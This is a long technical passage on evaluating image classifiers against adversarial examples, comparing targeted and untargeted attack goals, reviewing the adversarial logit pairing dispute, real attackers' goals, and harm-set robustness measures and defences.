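Confusion over this asymmetry played a part in a well-known failure. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence for ImageNet, where adversarial training had not yet worked well. Logits are a network's raw scores. Adversarial training teaches a network to give a picture x and its attacked version x′ the same label, but not that the two pictures are alike in any other way. Logit pairing adds a penalty for differences between their scores:

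training loss + λ × average difference between f(x) and f(x′)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training took about six days on 53 processors.

At a budget of 16/255, the researchers reported an accuracy of 27.9% against an attacker who knows the weights. Their version of adversarial training reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. They tried eight kinds of attack and reported the lowest accuracy. But all eight aimed at a random label or the least likely one, and none took more than 10 steps. They also used targeted attacks during training.

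They justified the choice of goal by citing Athalye and colleagues, who they said had called accuracy under targeted attacks much more meaningful on ImageNet because untargeted attacks can merely confuse similar dog breeds. They added that this agreed with earlier observations by Kurakin, one of the three. They reported the reason accurately, but they were wrong to apply advice from people who were breaking defences to a paper that proposed one.

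In July 2018 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Anish Athalye, one of whom had given the advice, published *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which objects that the advice doesn't extend to adversarial training or to showing that a defence is secure. They then attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps and random targets, they reached the accuracy of 0.6% and targeted success rate of 98.6% mentioned earlier.

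The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from two different networks. Kannan and colleagues, who designed the defence, accepted Engstrom and colleagues' result but told them that the published figures came from other models, which hadn't been released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) add in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the network Engstrom and colleagues tested had trained only on unaltered pictures, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training.

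Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested more models, including another released one for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the data set. They used random targets throughout and changed only the effort of the search:

| Tiny ImageNet model | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps from 100 starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training on attacked pictures only | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
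| The same with logit pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model looked best under the weak attack but was clearly the worst under the strong one. Adding logit pairing to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 pictures tested, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 4.2 points. Logit pairing helped more when only half of the training pictures were attacked, raising accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%.

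The original claim seems to have been wrong mainly because the attack used to test it searched too weakly. When Engstrom and colleagues ran a thorough attack, the untargeted version left an accuracy of 0.1%, only half a percentage point lower than the targeted version. The same mistake could have occurred in an untargeted evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues also tested logit squeezing, a method from the original paper that penalises large scores and needs less computation. On MNIST, its accuracy under an untargeted attack was 70.6% with the default settings and 5.0% after a more thorough search. In both cases, training had made the loss so uneven around each picture that short searches got stuck.

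The choice of goal hardly affected the final figure at a budget of 16/255, because a thorough attacker could reach almost any label on the released ImageNet network. At a smaller budget it could have made a large difference, as the results of Brendel and colleagues for a logit-pairing network suggest.

The attack's goal also affected training. A network trained against random or least likely targets gets little training against the nearest errors, which an untargeted attacker will find first. Engstrom and colleagues noted that this training no longer follows the formula behind adversarial training, because the inner step optimizes toward a chosen wrong label. Mosbach and colleagues confirmed on Tiny ImageNet that training with untargeted attacks led to higher accuracy under attack.

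### Both goals on the same ImageNet networks

A year after the logit-pairing dispute, Qin and colleagues published ImageNet results for both goals, reporting accuracy for the untargeted attack and, for random targets, the share of attacks that produced exactly the target label. "Denoising" is the defence by Xie and colleagues, and "local linearity" is Qin's method.

| Budget | Defence | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success rate, random targets |
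|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | Local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

On 1,000 pictures at 4/255, the untargeted attack made the adversarially trained network mislabel 295 that it had labelled correctly, while the targeted attack produced its chosen label about 5 times. This measurement shows how loose the first premise can be. With a success rate of 0.5% over 999 wrong labels, the targeted attack could reach about 5 of them for an average picture. The same calculation gives about 400 labels at 16/255.

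One column counts correct answers and the other counts hits on a target, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of the attacker's goal. Subtracting the two success rates in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues wouldn't isolate it either.

We also can't rank the defences at 4/255 from the random-target column. The difference between 0.5% and 0.4% is one picture in 1,000, and with only five successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. In the untargeted column, local linearity clearly beats adversarial training, by 73 pictures, but these figures don't show whether that advantage would help an owner who fears a particular label. All three defences stop more than 98% of attacks aimed at a random label, but an attacker who needs a similar label, such as another breed of dog, could succeed many times as often.

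The two halves of the table are also hard to compare exactly, because the networks differ between budgets. Qin and colleagues trained the rival defences themselves for 4/255 but used published ones for 16/255. The targeted success rate rises from under 1% to about 40%, which is too much for the change of networks alone to explain, but the exact size of the rise means little.

They doubted that 16/255 is a sensible budget for ImageNet. In the attacked pictures they saw what looked like parts of other objects laid over the original, so a person might also hesitate over some of them. They concluded that what should count as robustness on ImageNet needs debate. The logit-pairing claim was based on the same budget, at which even the best of these networks classifies only 7.5% of images correctly when any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

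### When any error is the right thing to count

Counting any error is right when every error does the owner about the same harm. A toll-road camera that reads number plates comes close to this case, because almost any misread character sends the bill to the wrong driver or to nobody. Counting any error is also right for tests of worst-case behaviour that don't assume an attacker, and for a general claim that a defence works, since the people who rely on that claim may each fear different errors.

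In all these cases the labels have to be distinct enough for a wrong one to be a real mistake. ImageNet in its usual form doesn't meet this condition. A tester could merge labels that the intended users wouldn't distinguish and then count every remaining error. The search for errors also has to be thorough and include some attacks aimed at particular labels.

An owner who fears only certain errors can still use the untargeted measure as a first screen. If a thorough attack causes almost no errors of any kind, he can skip the targeted tests for that budget and kind of change. If it causes many, he has to measure the errors he fears separately. At the usual budget, such an attack causes many errors even in the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench.

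## What attackers of deployed systems want

One argument for targeted tests is that real attackers usually have a particular wrong output in mind, as does a thief who wants a bank to take him for one of its customers. But someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match only needs the copyright filter not to recognise it.

The boxing match comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique of research on defences against adversarial examples. The paper lists plausible attacks on real products and explicitly calls three of them untargeted: streaming the match illegally, posting intimate pictures to harass somebody, and sending email spam. These examples are weaker counterevidence than they seem because each filter can only block or allow, so any error on a given input is also one particular error. The argument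 needs a separate test for each kind of system, and face recognition is a good first test because it can have many possible answers.

### Faces: passing as someone else, or as nobody in particular

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tested both dodging and impersonation with patterned eyeglass frames. They used the weights of a face classifier to compute a pattern for the frames, printed it, and photographed themselves wearing the frames.

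Dodging worked in most photographs for every wearer, but impersonation worked nearly every time for some pairs of wearer and target and rarely for others. A company would therefore learn little from an average over all pairs about whether a particular intruder could pass as its finance director.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an intruder would choose such glasses. In their scenario, a guard stands next to the camera and may compare the visitor with the picture that the system returns. A good prosthetic mask would work better because it could also fool the guard. They find another case more convincing, in which a group of banned people wants to get any one member past the cameras. The guards don't know the banned faces and only watch for suspicious behaviour, so each member can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face.

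A group trying to get one member past a face-recognition camera accepts almost any wrong label. It is also indiscriminate about inputs, since it doesn't matter which member gets in. A test of how often one fixed person dodges the camera would underestimate the group's chances, because the group can send whichever member the system recognises worst.

The international standard on presentation attacks, ISO/IEC 30107, makes the same distinction under other names. In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor something false, such as a mask or a photograph. An impostor wants the system to match him to another person, while a concealer wants to avoid being matched to his own record.

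NIST scores impersonation and evasion separately when it evaluates face presentation-attack detection, which is software that judges whether the face in front of a camera is genuine. A bank that checks its customers by phone camera needs the impersonation score, and a police force looking for wanted people in a crowd needs the evasion score.

A complete attack has to get past both the detection software and the recognition model, so neither score alone is its success rate. If the detection software misses 10% of masks and the recognition model accepts 30% of those as the claimed person, the impostor succeeds 3% of the time. A concealer also has to get his mask past the detector, but he then needs the recognition model to fail to match him.

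### Identity fraud, with and without a wrong label

MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public collection of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Two of its cases concern identity checks. In one, two people in China replaced the live camera feed in a face check with prepared video, gained access to a tax system, and issued false invoices through a shell company. In the other, a man in the United States made fake driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs. He wore the same wigs in the selfies that ID.me, an identity-checking service, compared with the licences, then claimed unemployment benefits in the stolen names.

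Both frauds are impersonation, which fits the claim that real attacks are targeted, but neither clearly fooled the face recognition model. In the ID.me case, the face comparison was correct, because the licence and the selfie showed the same man, but the service failed to notice that the licence was false. In the Chinese case, the model may also have been right about whose face the video showed, while the system wrongly accepted that a live person was in front of the camera. Measuring the model's targeted success rate at 8/255 would not have exposed either weakness.

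Gilmer and colleagues assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error, but add that if the attacker has an easier way to reach his goal, the usual experiments may leave out something important about the system's security. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives a laboratory example. An attacker prepares a picture that turns into a different one when the system shrinks it to the size the model needs. The model then correctly labels the picture it receives, but that isn't the picture people saw.

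Whether a deepfake counts as an attack on machine learning depends on whether it is meant to deceive a model or a person. A faked video played to an automated face check is an attack on the check, but if it is played to a bank clerk, the target is the clerk and no recognition model gives a wrong label. The AI Incident Database's *Report 4283*, for example, concerns a phishing scam with a spoofed call from Google, purportedly driven by AI. It belongs in a count of crimes committed with AI, but it doesn't show whether attackers of classifiers want specific errors.

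Fraud records are also more likely to include impostors than concealers. An impostor who steals money leaves a victim, a loss and perhaps a court case. When a concealer gets past a camera, the system raises no alarm, so nobody has a reason to file a report. The known cases therefore can't show which goal is more common.

### Malware, spam and forbidden content: one direction only

People who write malware want detectors to classify it as harmless. Spammers want their advertisements delivered, and people who post forbidden pictures want the pictures to stay online. They gain nothing when a filter blocks somebody else's harmless file or message, unless they are trying to damage a competitor or make the filter unusable.

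One phishing contest rewarded what a phisher wants, making phishing pages pass as honest ones. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change their code so that the pages looked the same in a browser but fooled seven detectors. A page fooled a detector if the detector's estimated probability of phishing fell below 0.1. Each success earned one point, for a maximum of 70, and nobody could earn points by making an honest page look like phishing. The rule about appearance also matters, because a thief can't use a page that passes the detectors but no longer resembles a bank's login page. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues studied how users perceive adversarial phishing pages.

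An attacker who wants to get past a filter with several forbidden categories needs a targeted attack. Suppose a moderation model has the labels "nudity", "hate speech", "gun sale" and "allowed", and the site removes everything in the first three. Someone who posts a pornographic picture needs the label "allowed" and gains nothing if the model labels it "hate speech". An untargeted test would count that mistake as a success and overstate the danger. Gilmer and colleagues can call their moderation example untargeted because they treat the decision as a choice between blocking and not blocking.

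Some malware detectors also name the family a program belongs to, but the malware's author benefits only if the detector labels the program harmless. If the detector mistakes one family for another, it may still delete the file.

Even that label may not be enough, because a real service rarely relies on one model. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a Facebook employee, describe Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The first detects automation, such as scripts that post repeatedly. The second checks whether the account or access permission is legitimate, and the third detects unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content itself, and this is where the deep networks that researchers usually attack are mostly used.

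A spammer has to get past all four layers, and when he fails he usually can't tell which one stopped him. If his altered pictures fool the content model 90% of the time but the earlier layers stop 95% of them, only 4.5% appear on the site. The site's owner should measure this overall success rate, since testing the content model alone would give 90%.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool for testing models on tables of data, and applies it to a detector of network intrusions. AURORA reports several of the necessary measures: how often an attack produces a chosen label, how often it changes the model's answer at all, and a confusion matrix, which shows how many inputs moved from each label to each other label.

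For an intrusion detector, the most useful entry in the confusion matrix is the number of intrusions that an attack caused it to classify as "normal". AURORA also combines the targeted success rate, the rate of changed answers and the loss of accuracy into a single robustness score. That score makes models easier to compare, but a defender who cares about missed intrusions would have to look at the separate measurements.

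### Road signs, number plates and cheques

According to Gilmer and colleagues, a self-driving car misreading a stop sign is perhaps the most common example in papers on adversarial defences. They suppose that the attacker wants to make cars crash. The dangerous labels are then those that tell the car to drive on, such as a speed limit or a sign that gives it priority. A car that mistakes the stop sign for a "no entry" sign will probably stop anyway, and one that mistakes it for a yield sign may at least slow down.

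The most dangerous error may be a missed sign rather than a wrong label. A car has to find a sign in the camera picture before it can label it, and classifier experiments that start from a cropped picture of a sign leave out this step. An attacker who wants a crash therefore has a goal between the usual targeted and indiscriminate ones. Several errors would serve him, including a missed sign, but many wrong labels are harmless.

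An attacker who targets a road sign has easier methods than fooling the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that he could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any weather. Signs already get knocked over, so car makers have to design for missing signs whether or not anyone attacks the classifier. The example comes from researchers, not from a record of crimes, so it isn't evidence of what malicious people have wanted from road-sign classifiers.

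Attacks on number plate cameras are closer to untargeted. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding ticket doesn't care which wrong number the camera reads. But if a human reviewer looks at doubtful photographs, fooling the software achieves little. Gilmer and colleagues think such a driver would prefer a method that also defeats the reviewer, such as a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in photographs.

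Someone who alters a cheque to fool an automatic reader wants the machine to read a larger amount. Many larger amounts would do, but a smaller one would cost him money. If a test counted any misread digit as a success, it would include errors that lose the attacker money, and if it counted only one exact amount, it would miss most of the profitable ones. The bank might also reverse the payment once a teller looked at the picture of the cheque.

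### The objection to small changes

Experiments differ from practice in the limits they place on the attacker, as well as in the output the attacker chooses. Gilmer and colleagues found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a randomly chosen test picture, may change it only by a small amount, and tries to cause a specific or a generic error. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for instance, can crop the picture because the viewers don't mind. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes the milder complaint that it is unclear how the usual rules apply to deployed vision systems.

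To show what the rules leave out, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under its own per-pixel limit. They left each digit intact but changed the background as much as they liked, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, they drew a line at a random angle across the picture and tried again if the network still classified the digit correctly. For half of the pictures, six tries or fewer were enough. The attacker needed no access to the weights, and a person could still read the digits.

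They also describe a test-set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified pictures and hopes for a mistake. Adversarial training makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on such pictures. The attacker would succeed about 2.6 times as often against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues as against their ordinary one. This ratio applies only if any error would satisfy him. If he needed a particular label, he would seldom get it from a random mistake, unless he could choose freely among many starting pictures.

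Ian Goodfellow, one of the critique's own authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He held that errors an attacker can find and repeat easily matter more than their number, and that a defender should weigh performance with and without an attacker according to the conditions he expects. Suppose a share q of all inputs comes from attackers. The defended model then has the higher overall accuracy if

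q × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − q) × (accuracy lost without attack)

which is the same as

q > loss ÷ (loss + gain)

For the adversarial logit pairing model of Kannan and colleagues, the threshold was 7.1%, so the gain was about 13 times the loss. But the gain was measured with a ten-step attack, and later tests of logit pairing showed how much such short attacks can miss. If a better attack halved the gain, the threshold would rise to about 13%. The gain also depends on the attacker's goal, so an owner who fears only one wrong label needs to calculate the gain from that error.

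### What studies of real attacks have counted

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory, first by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six. These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a journalist who reports a fraud is unlikely to use either term, and a company whose filter has failed has little reason to disclose it.

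They then examined a commercial phishing detector that combines several image models. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and for the 40 most imitated web domains it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these by eye until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. These are the most frequent tricks on the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
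|---|---|
| Company name written in another style | 25 |
| Logo made blurry | 23 |
| Picture cropped | 20 |
| Company name left out | 16 |
| Logo left out | 13 |
| Another logo used instead | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Several forms or images on one page | 10 |

The full list also includes changed backgrounds, disguised "log in" texts and masking. Its counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used methods like these, which don't require a gradient, for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures.

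A phisher has different goals for different parts of this system. One of the image models identifies logos and can presumably recognize many companies. If the phisher is imitating a bank, he probably doesn't care whether that model identifies another company or finds no logo, as long as it doesn't identify the bank, so his goal for that model is untargeted. But he needs one particular output from the whole system, that the page is harmless. A researcher who tested only the logo model and one who tested the whole detector would give different but correct descriptions of the same attack.

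Fooling one part of the detector may not be enough for an attacker. ATLAS lists this study among its cases. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, the pages evaded the model that compares their appearance with known brands, but other components of the detector still worked.

The sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, and this gap could matter. A skilled attacker would push a page's score far into the harmless range, so the page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that nobody can tell with certainty from a finished page whether its maker used guesswork or computed gradients. In their slides for a 2023 conference, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

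Newer work hasn't closed this gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that a real attacker might instead try random changes to a file and keep the best. That attacker would still want the detector to miss the malware.

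Larger collections of cases mix crimes with experiments. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, analysed 89 attack scenarios from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and the research literature, and described them as real-world attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mainly from ATLAS, and objected that academics had carried out some of them without malice. Researchers chose the goals in those cases, so using them as evidence of what criminals want would be circular.

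Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*When Your AI Becomes a Target*, 2024) combined earlier and newly collected reports into a database of 32 security incidents. They found that many resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. They warn that published reports usually leave out crucial information about the company and its AI application, which prevents a thorough study of the attackers' motives. Even if every report stated the attacker's goal clearly and the 32 incidents were a random sample, a goal behind half of them could plausibly account for anywhere from about a third to two thirds of such attacks.

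### What practitioners know

Surveys can't easily fill this gap, because the people who run a model see its inputs but not the attacker's intentions. Respondents can report what an outsider could do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, of whom 201 answered every question. Only 4.1% described systems that gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. The share rises to 34.6% for black-box attacks, which don't require access to the model itself.

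About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, a similar share set no limit, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Yet eight of the 11 black-box attacks in a survey that the researchers used for comparison needed 100 to 1,000 queries.

This comparison doesn't distinguish targeted attacks from untargeted ones. That probably makes some attacks look more practical than they are for an attacker who needs a particular label, since getting that label will often take more queries than causing just any error. The sample also leans towards Europe and North America, and it measures opportunity but doesn't estimate how often anyone attempted either kind of attack.

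The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Four teams got the maximum score in the phishing contest. The winners used 320 queries, which two people submitted over 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. The third-placed contestant used 608 queries, but worked alone and finished in 12 days. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, as saying that the hard part of such an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than computing the best change. A criminal who can get one easily made variant past a filter has little reason to look for the smallest change or the hardest label.

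Research papers, by contrast, mostly study other systems. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% tested a real machine-learning system. A count of attack goals in such papers would therefore mainly reflect what researchers chose to study.

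### Which goal fits which system

The table lists what an attacker would want from each system and what its owner could measure. The rows for road signs, cheques and voice assistants are based on plausible scenarios. For voice assistants, Gilmer and colleagues imagine a sound in an advertisement or voicemail that makes a home device unlock a door or buy something.

| System | Output the attacker wants | Type of goal | Measure that would fit |
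|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check against one claimed person | "Match" | The only possible error for an impostor | Share of false identities that pass the whole check |
| Face-recognition lock that opens for many people | Any admitted person's name, or one in particular | A set of labels, or one label | Share of intruders who get in, counted separately for each goal |
| Camera looking for banned people | Any answer except a banned person's name | Nearly untargeted | Share of banned people the system misses |
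| Spam, phishing or malware filter | "Harmless" | One direction of error | Share of harmful items that get through and still work |
| Moderation with several forbidden categories | "Allowed" | Targeted | Share of forbidden posts that stay online |
| Copyright filter | "No match" | One direction of error | Share of watchable copies that stay online |
| Road-sign recognition | A label that tells the car to drive on, or no sign found | A set of errors | Share of approaches at which the car fails to stop |
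| Speed camera that reads number plates | Any number except the driver's own | Untargeted | Share of speeding drivers who get no ticket |
| Automatic cheque reader | Any larger amount | A set of errors | Money wrongly paid out |
| Voice assistant | One harmful command | Targeted | Share of recordings that trigger that command |

The claim that realistic attacks are mostly targeted is true for voice commands, for impersonating one chosen person, and for moderation systems in which only one label lets a post stay online. It is false for drivers who hide their number plates and for most people who hide from cameras. For filters that only block or allow, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, but it still matters whether the attacker wants something blocked or allowed. Attacks on road signs and cheques are neither strictly targeted nor untargeted, because several errors would help the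 attacker but others would not.

Existing records don't show which of these goals is most common overall. The best-documented attackers are phishers and fraudsters who wanted a harmful page or a false identity to pass as legitimate. Companies see such attacks daily or learn of them through financial losses, whereas successful concealment may leave no trace.

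## Measuring only the errors that do harm

Several attackers in the previous section would profit from some wrong labels but not from others. To measure their success directly, a tester first writes down the harm set, meaning the pairs of true label and wrong label that would damage the system's owner or users. If H is the harm set, y the true label and c(x′) the classifier's answer to the altered image, an attack succeeds if

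(y, c(x′)) ∈ H

Both standard goals are special cases. The attack is untargeted if H contains all K(K − 1) pairs, and targeted if H contains just one pair for each true label. Many real harm sets lie in between. At the company's door, an intruder's true label is one of the 20 barred people or "unknown", and the harmful answers are the names of the 200 employees, so 4,200 of the 48,620 pairs are harmful.

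### Road signs that make cars brake

Lin and colleagues consider an attacker who alters German speed limit signs and signs that end a limit. He wants cars to slow down so suddenly that the vehicles behind hit them. A misreading helps the attacker if the car mistakes the altered sign for one of three signs that require an immediate stop, or for a speed limit no higher than half the real one.

| True sign | Harmful readings | Number, out of 42 wrong labels |
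|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | Stop, no entry, no vehicles | 3 |
| 60 km/h | The same three, 20 km/h, 30 km/h | 5 |
| 120 km/h | The same three, 20 km/h, 30 km/h, 50 km/h, 60 km/h | 7 |

In an untargeted test, the attacker succeeds if the model classifies a 120 sign as 100, though that error would hardly cause a crash. In a test with one random target, the target label would be harmful only one time in six for the 120 sign and one time in 14 for the 20 sign.

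Lin and colleagues call their measure group-based robustness. It is the share of attempts in which the attacker fails to produce any harmful pair, so a harmless misreading counts in the defender's favour. The most reliable way to measure it is to run a separate targeted attack for each harmful label, which takes seven searches for a 120 sign. They also offer a faster method that needs only one search. With T for the set of harmful labels and zᵢ for the network's raw score for label i, the program reduces

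Σ over i ∉ T of max(0, zᵢ − max over t ∈ T of zₜ)

This sum reaches zero when some harmful label scores at least as high as every harmless one, and a tiny added margin rules out ties. On ImageNet with 50 harmful labels, the separate attacks took 279 seconds for ten pictures and the single search took about 5. But on face recognition, the faster methods sometimes succeeded only 0.30 times as often as the separate attacks. If the true success rate were 60%, a test using a faster method could give 18%, so the slow method is the better choice for an owner's final figure.

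### A thousand copies of five networks

To test whether the standard measures already capture this risk, Lin and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of five network designs with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, and another 100 of each with a limit of 0.5 on overall length. All copies of a design at a given budget were trained on the same signs in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Within each of the ten sets, they correlated group-based robustness with ordinary accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness.

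The correlations were weak, between −0.4 and 0.4. The paper's text gives this range for all ten sets, but a caption gives it for most of them. Even at 0.4, one measure accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. A company that trains several copies of a network and sells the one with the best untargeted score would therefore do little to protect drivers from sudden braking.

This finding is much weaker evidence about comparisons between different defences. Copies of one network have similar scores, and a small range of scores tends to produce a weak correlation. Suppose a model's group-based score equals its untargeted score plus an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the untargeted scores of the copies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 0.32. If those of a collection of different defences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the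 correlation is 0.96, even though the relation between the two scores is the same. Showing that a leaderboard such as RobustBench misleads buyers with a particular harm set would require calculating the correlation across the defences on it.

### One face model, many scores

The face-recognition experiment varies the harm set and keeps the model fixed. Lin and colleagues trained a network to recognise 60 people, using a form of adversarial training in which the attacker may repaint a rectangular patch of the picture. The network labelled 98.25% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.43% under an untargeted attack with patterned eyeglasses. With ordinary training, the same network labelled 99.80% and 9.14% correctly.

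They then drew 75 random pairs of groups, one of attackers and one of victims, with 10 to 50 people in each group. An attack succeeded if an attacker passed as any of the victims. The group-based score varied widely with the choice of groups, and some of the standard measures fell outside its range. Part of the variation comes from group size, since an attacker with more possible victims succeeds more often. The score also depends on which people are in the groups, as a related experiment with a bank vault shows.

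The vault opens only if the system recognises three different members of staff. A list of harmful pairs can't express this condition, because no single impersonation does any damage on its own. The full definition of group-based robustness therefore allows combinations of errors, every one of which the attackers must achieve. It also lets them choose who tries to pass as whom. Simulated burglars who first tried the impersonations they estimated to be most promising needed 12% to 49% as many attempts on the face model as burglars who chose at random.

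For the same face model, Lin and colleagues drew five burglars and five staff members at random, four times. Although the group sizes were the same each time, the share of break-ins that failed was 25%, 27%, 84% and 73%. A bank therefore can't infer its own risk from the 45.43%, or even from another bank's group-based score.

### Training against harmful errors

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give every altered picture its correct label. Lin and colleagues relax this requirement. They train the network to label all unaltered pictures correctly, but penalise it on a burglar's altered picture only if a staff member's label scores too high, not if it mistakes the burglar for another burglar.

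They started from the face model above and trained it for one more pass through the data with this method. For a fair comparison, they also gave the standard defence one more pass. These are the shares of break-ins that failed when one burglar was allowed to impersonate several people:

| Random choice of groups | Standard defence | Standard defence, one more pass | Defence against harmful errors |
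|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 31% | 89% |
| 2 | 27% | 38% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 55% | 97% |
| 4 | 73% | 68% | 84% |

The paper's headline claim, that the defence raises group-based robustness by up to 3.52 times, comes from comparing 89% with 25%. Against the standard defence with equal training, the improvement is about 2.9 times in that row and between 1.2 and 1.8 times in the others. The new defence did best in all four rows, but one extra pass of standard training moved the third score from 84% to 55%, so results from single training runs are rather unstable.

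Overall accuracy stayed at 98% or 99%. The researchers also checked accuracy on the staff's own photographs, because a network could get a perfect security score by never recognising any staff. In the first row, this accuracy fell from 97% to 92%, a difference of two photographs out of 38.

A bank would find it hard to copy the method exactly, because the network trained on pictures of the burglars. Getting such pictures is feasible for people on a barred list, but the experiment doesn't show how well the protection would carry over to people the network wasn't trained on.

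### Giving each error a cost

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, trained networks for harm sets other than the two standard ones, although Lin and colleagues later wrote that they had found no defence designed for such sets. Zhang and Evans start from a cost matrix C, a table whose entry C(j, k) is the damage done when an attacker turns an input of class j into one that the classifier labels k. If every entry is 0 or 1, the matrix is a harm set.

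They use a certified defence by Wong and Kolter that calculates, for each picture and each wrong label k, a guaranteed minimum J(k) for the correct label's lead over k. If J(k) is positive, no permitted change can produce k. This gives two measures, both limited to pictures from classes where some error has a cost:

- Robust error is the share of these pictures for which the program can't rule out every harmful label.
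- Robust cost is the sum of the costs of all labels it can't rule out, averaged over these pictures.

Both are upper limits, since the program may fail to rule out a label that no attacker could actually produce. In training, Zhang and Evans add a penalty to the ordinary loss for each picture with correct label y:

log(1 + Σ over harmful k of C(y, k) · exp(−J(k)))

The penalty is large if a very harmful label could come close to being chosen, and harmless labels add nothing to it. A number α sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary accuracy. Some of their results follow, for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. "Standard" is Wong and Kolter's defence against all errors.

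| Errors that count as harmful | Robust error, standard | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Error on unaltered images, standard | Error on unaltered images, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39% | 3.00% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.39% | 3.29% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.39% | 3.37% |
| MNIST: odd digit read as any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.39% | 3.30% |
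| CIFAR-10: frog labelled bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 31.80% | 27.88% |
| CIFAR-10: dog given any other label | 57.20% | 28.90% | 31.80% | 30.69% |
| CIFAR-10: anything else labelled ship | 9.42% | 3.06% | 31.80% | 24.80% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicle labelled as an animal | 12.07% | 8.00% | 31.80% | 27.60% |

Protecting against fewer errors generally reduced each one more, with practically no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Across all 13 MNIST tasks with a simple harm set, the error on these pictures rose by at most 0.13 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 it fell in every task, by up to 7 points. Zhang and Evans explain that the standard defence uses much of the network's capacity to prevent errors that don't matter.

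Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the new objective's separate term for accuracy on unaltered pictures and its tunable α, since the standard defence used for comparison has neither. A fairer comparison would train with the new objective twice, first with a weight of 1 on every error and then with weights on only the harmful ones.

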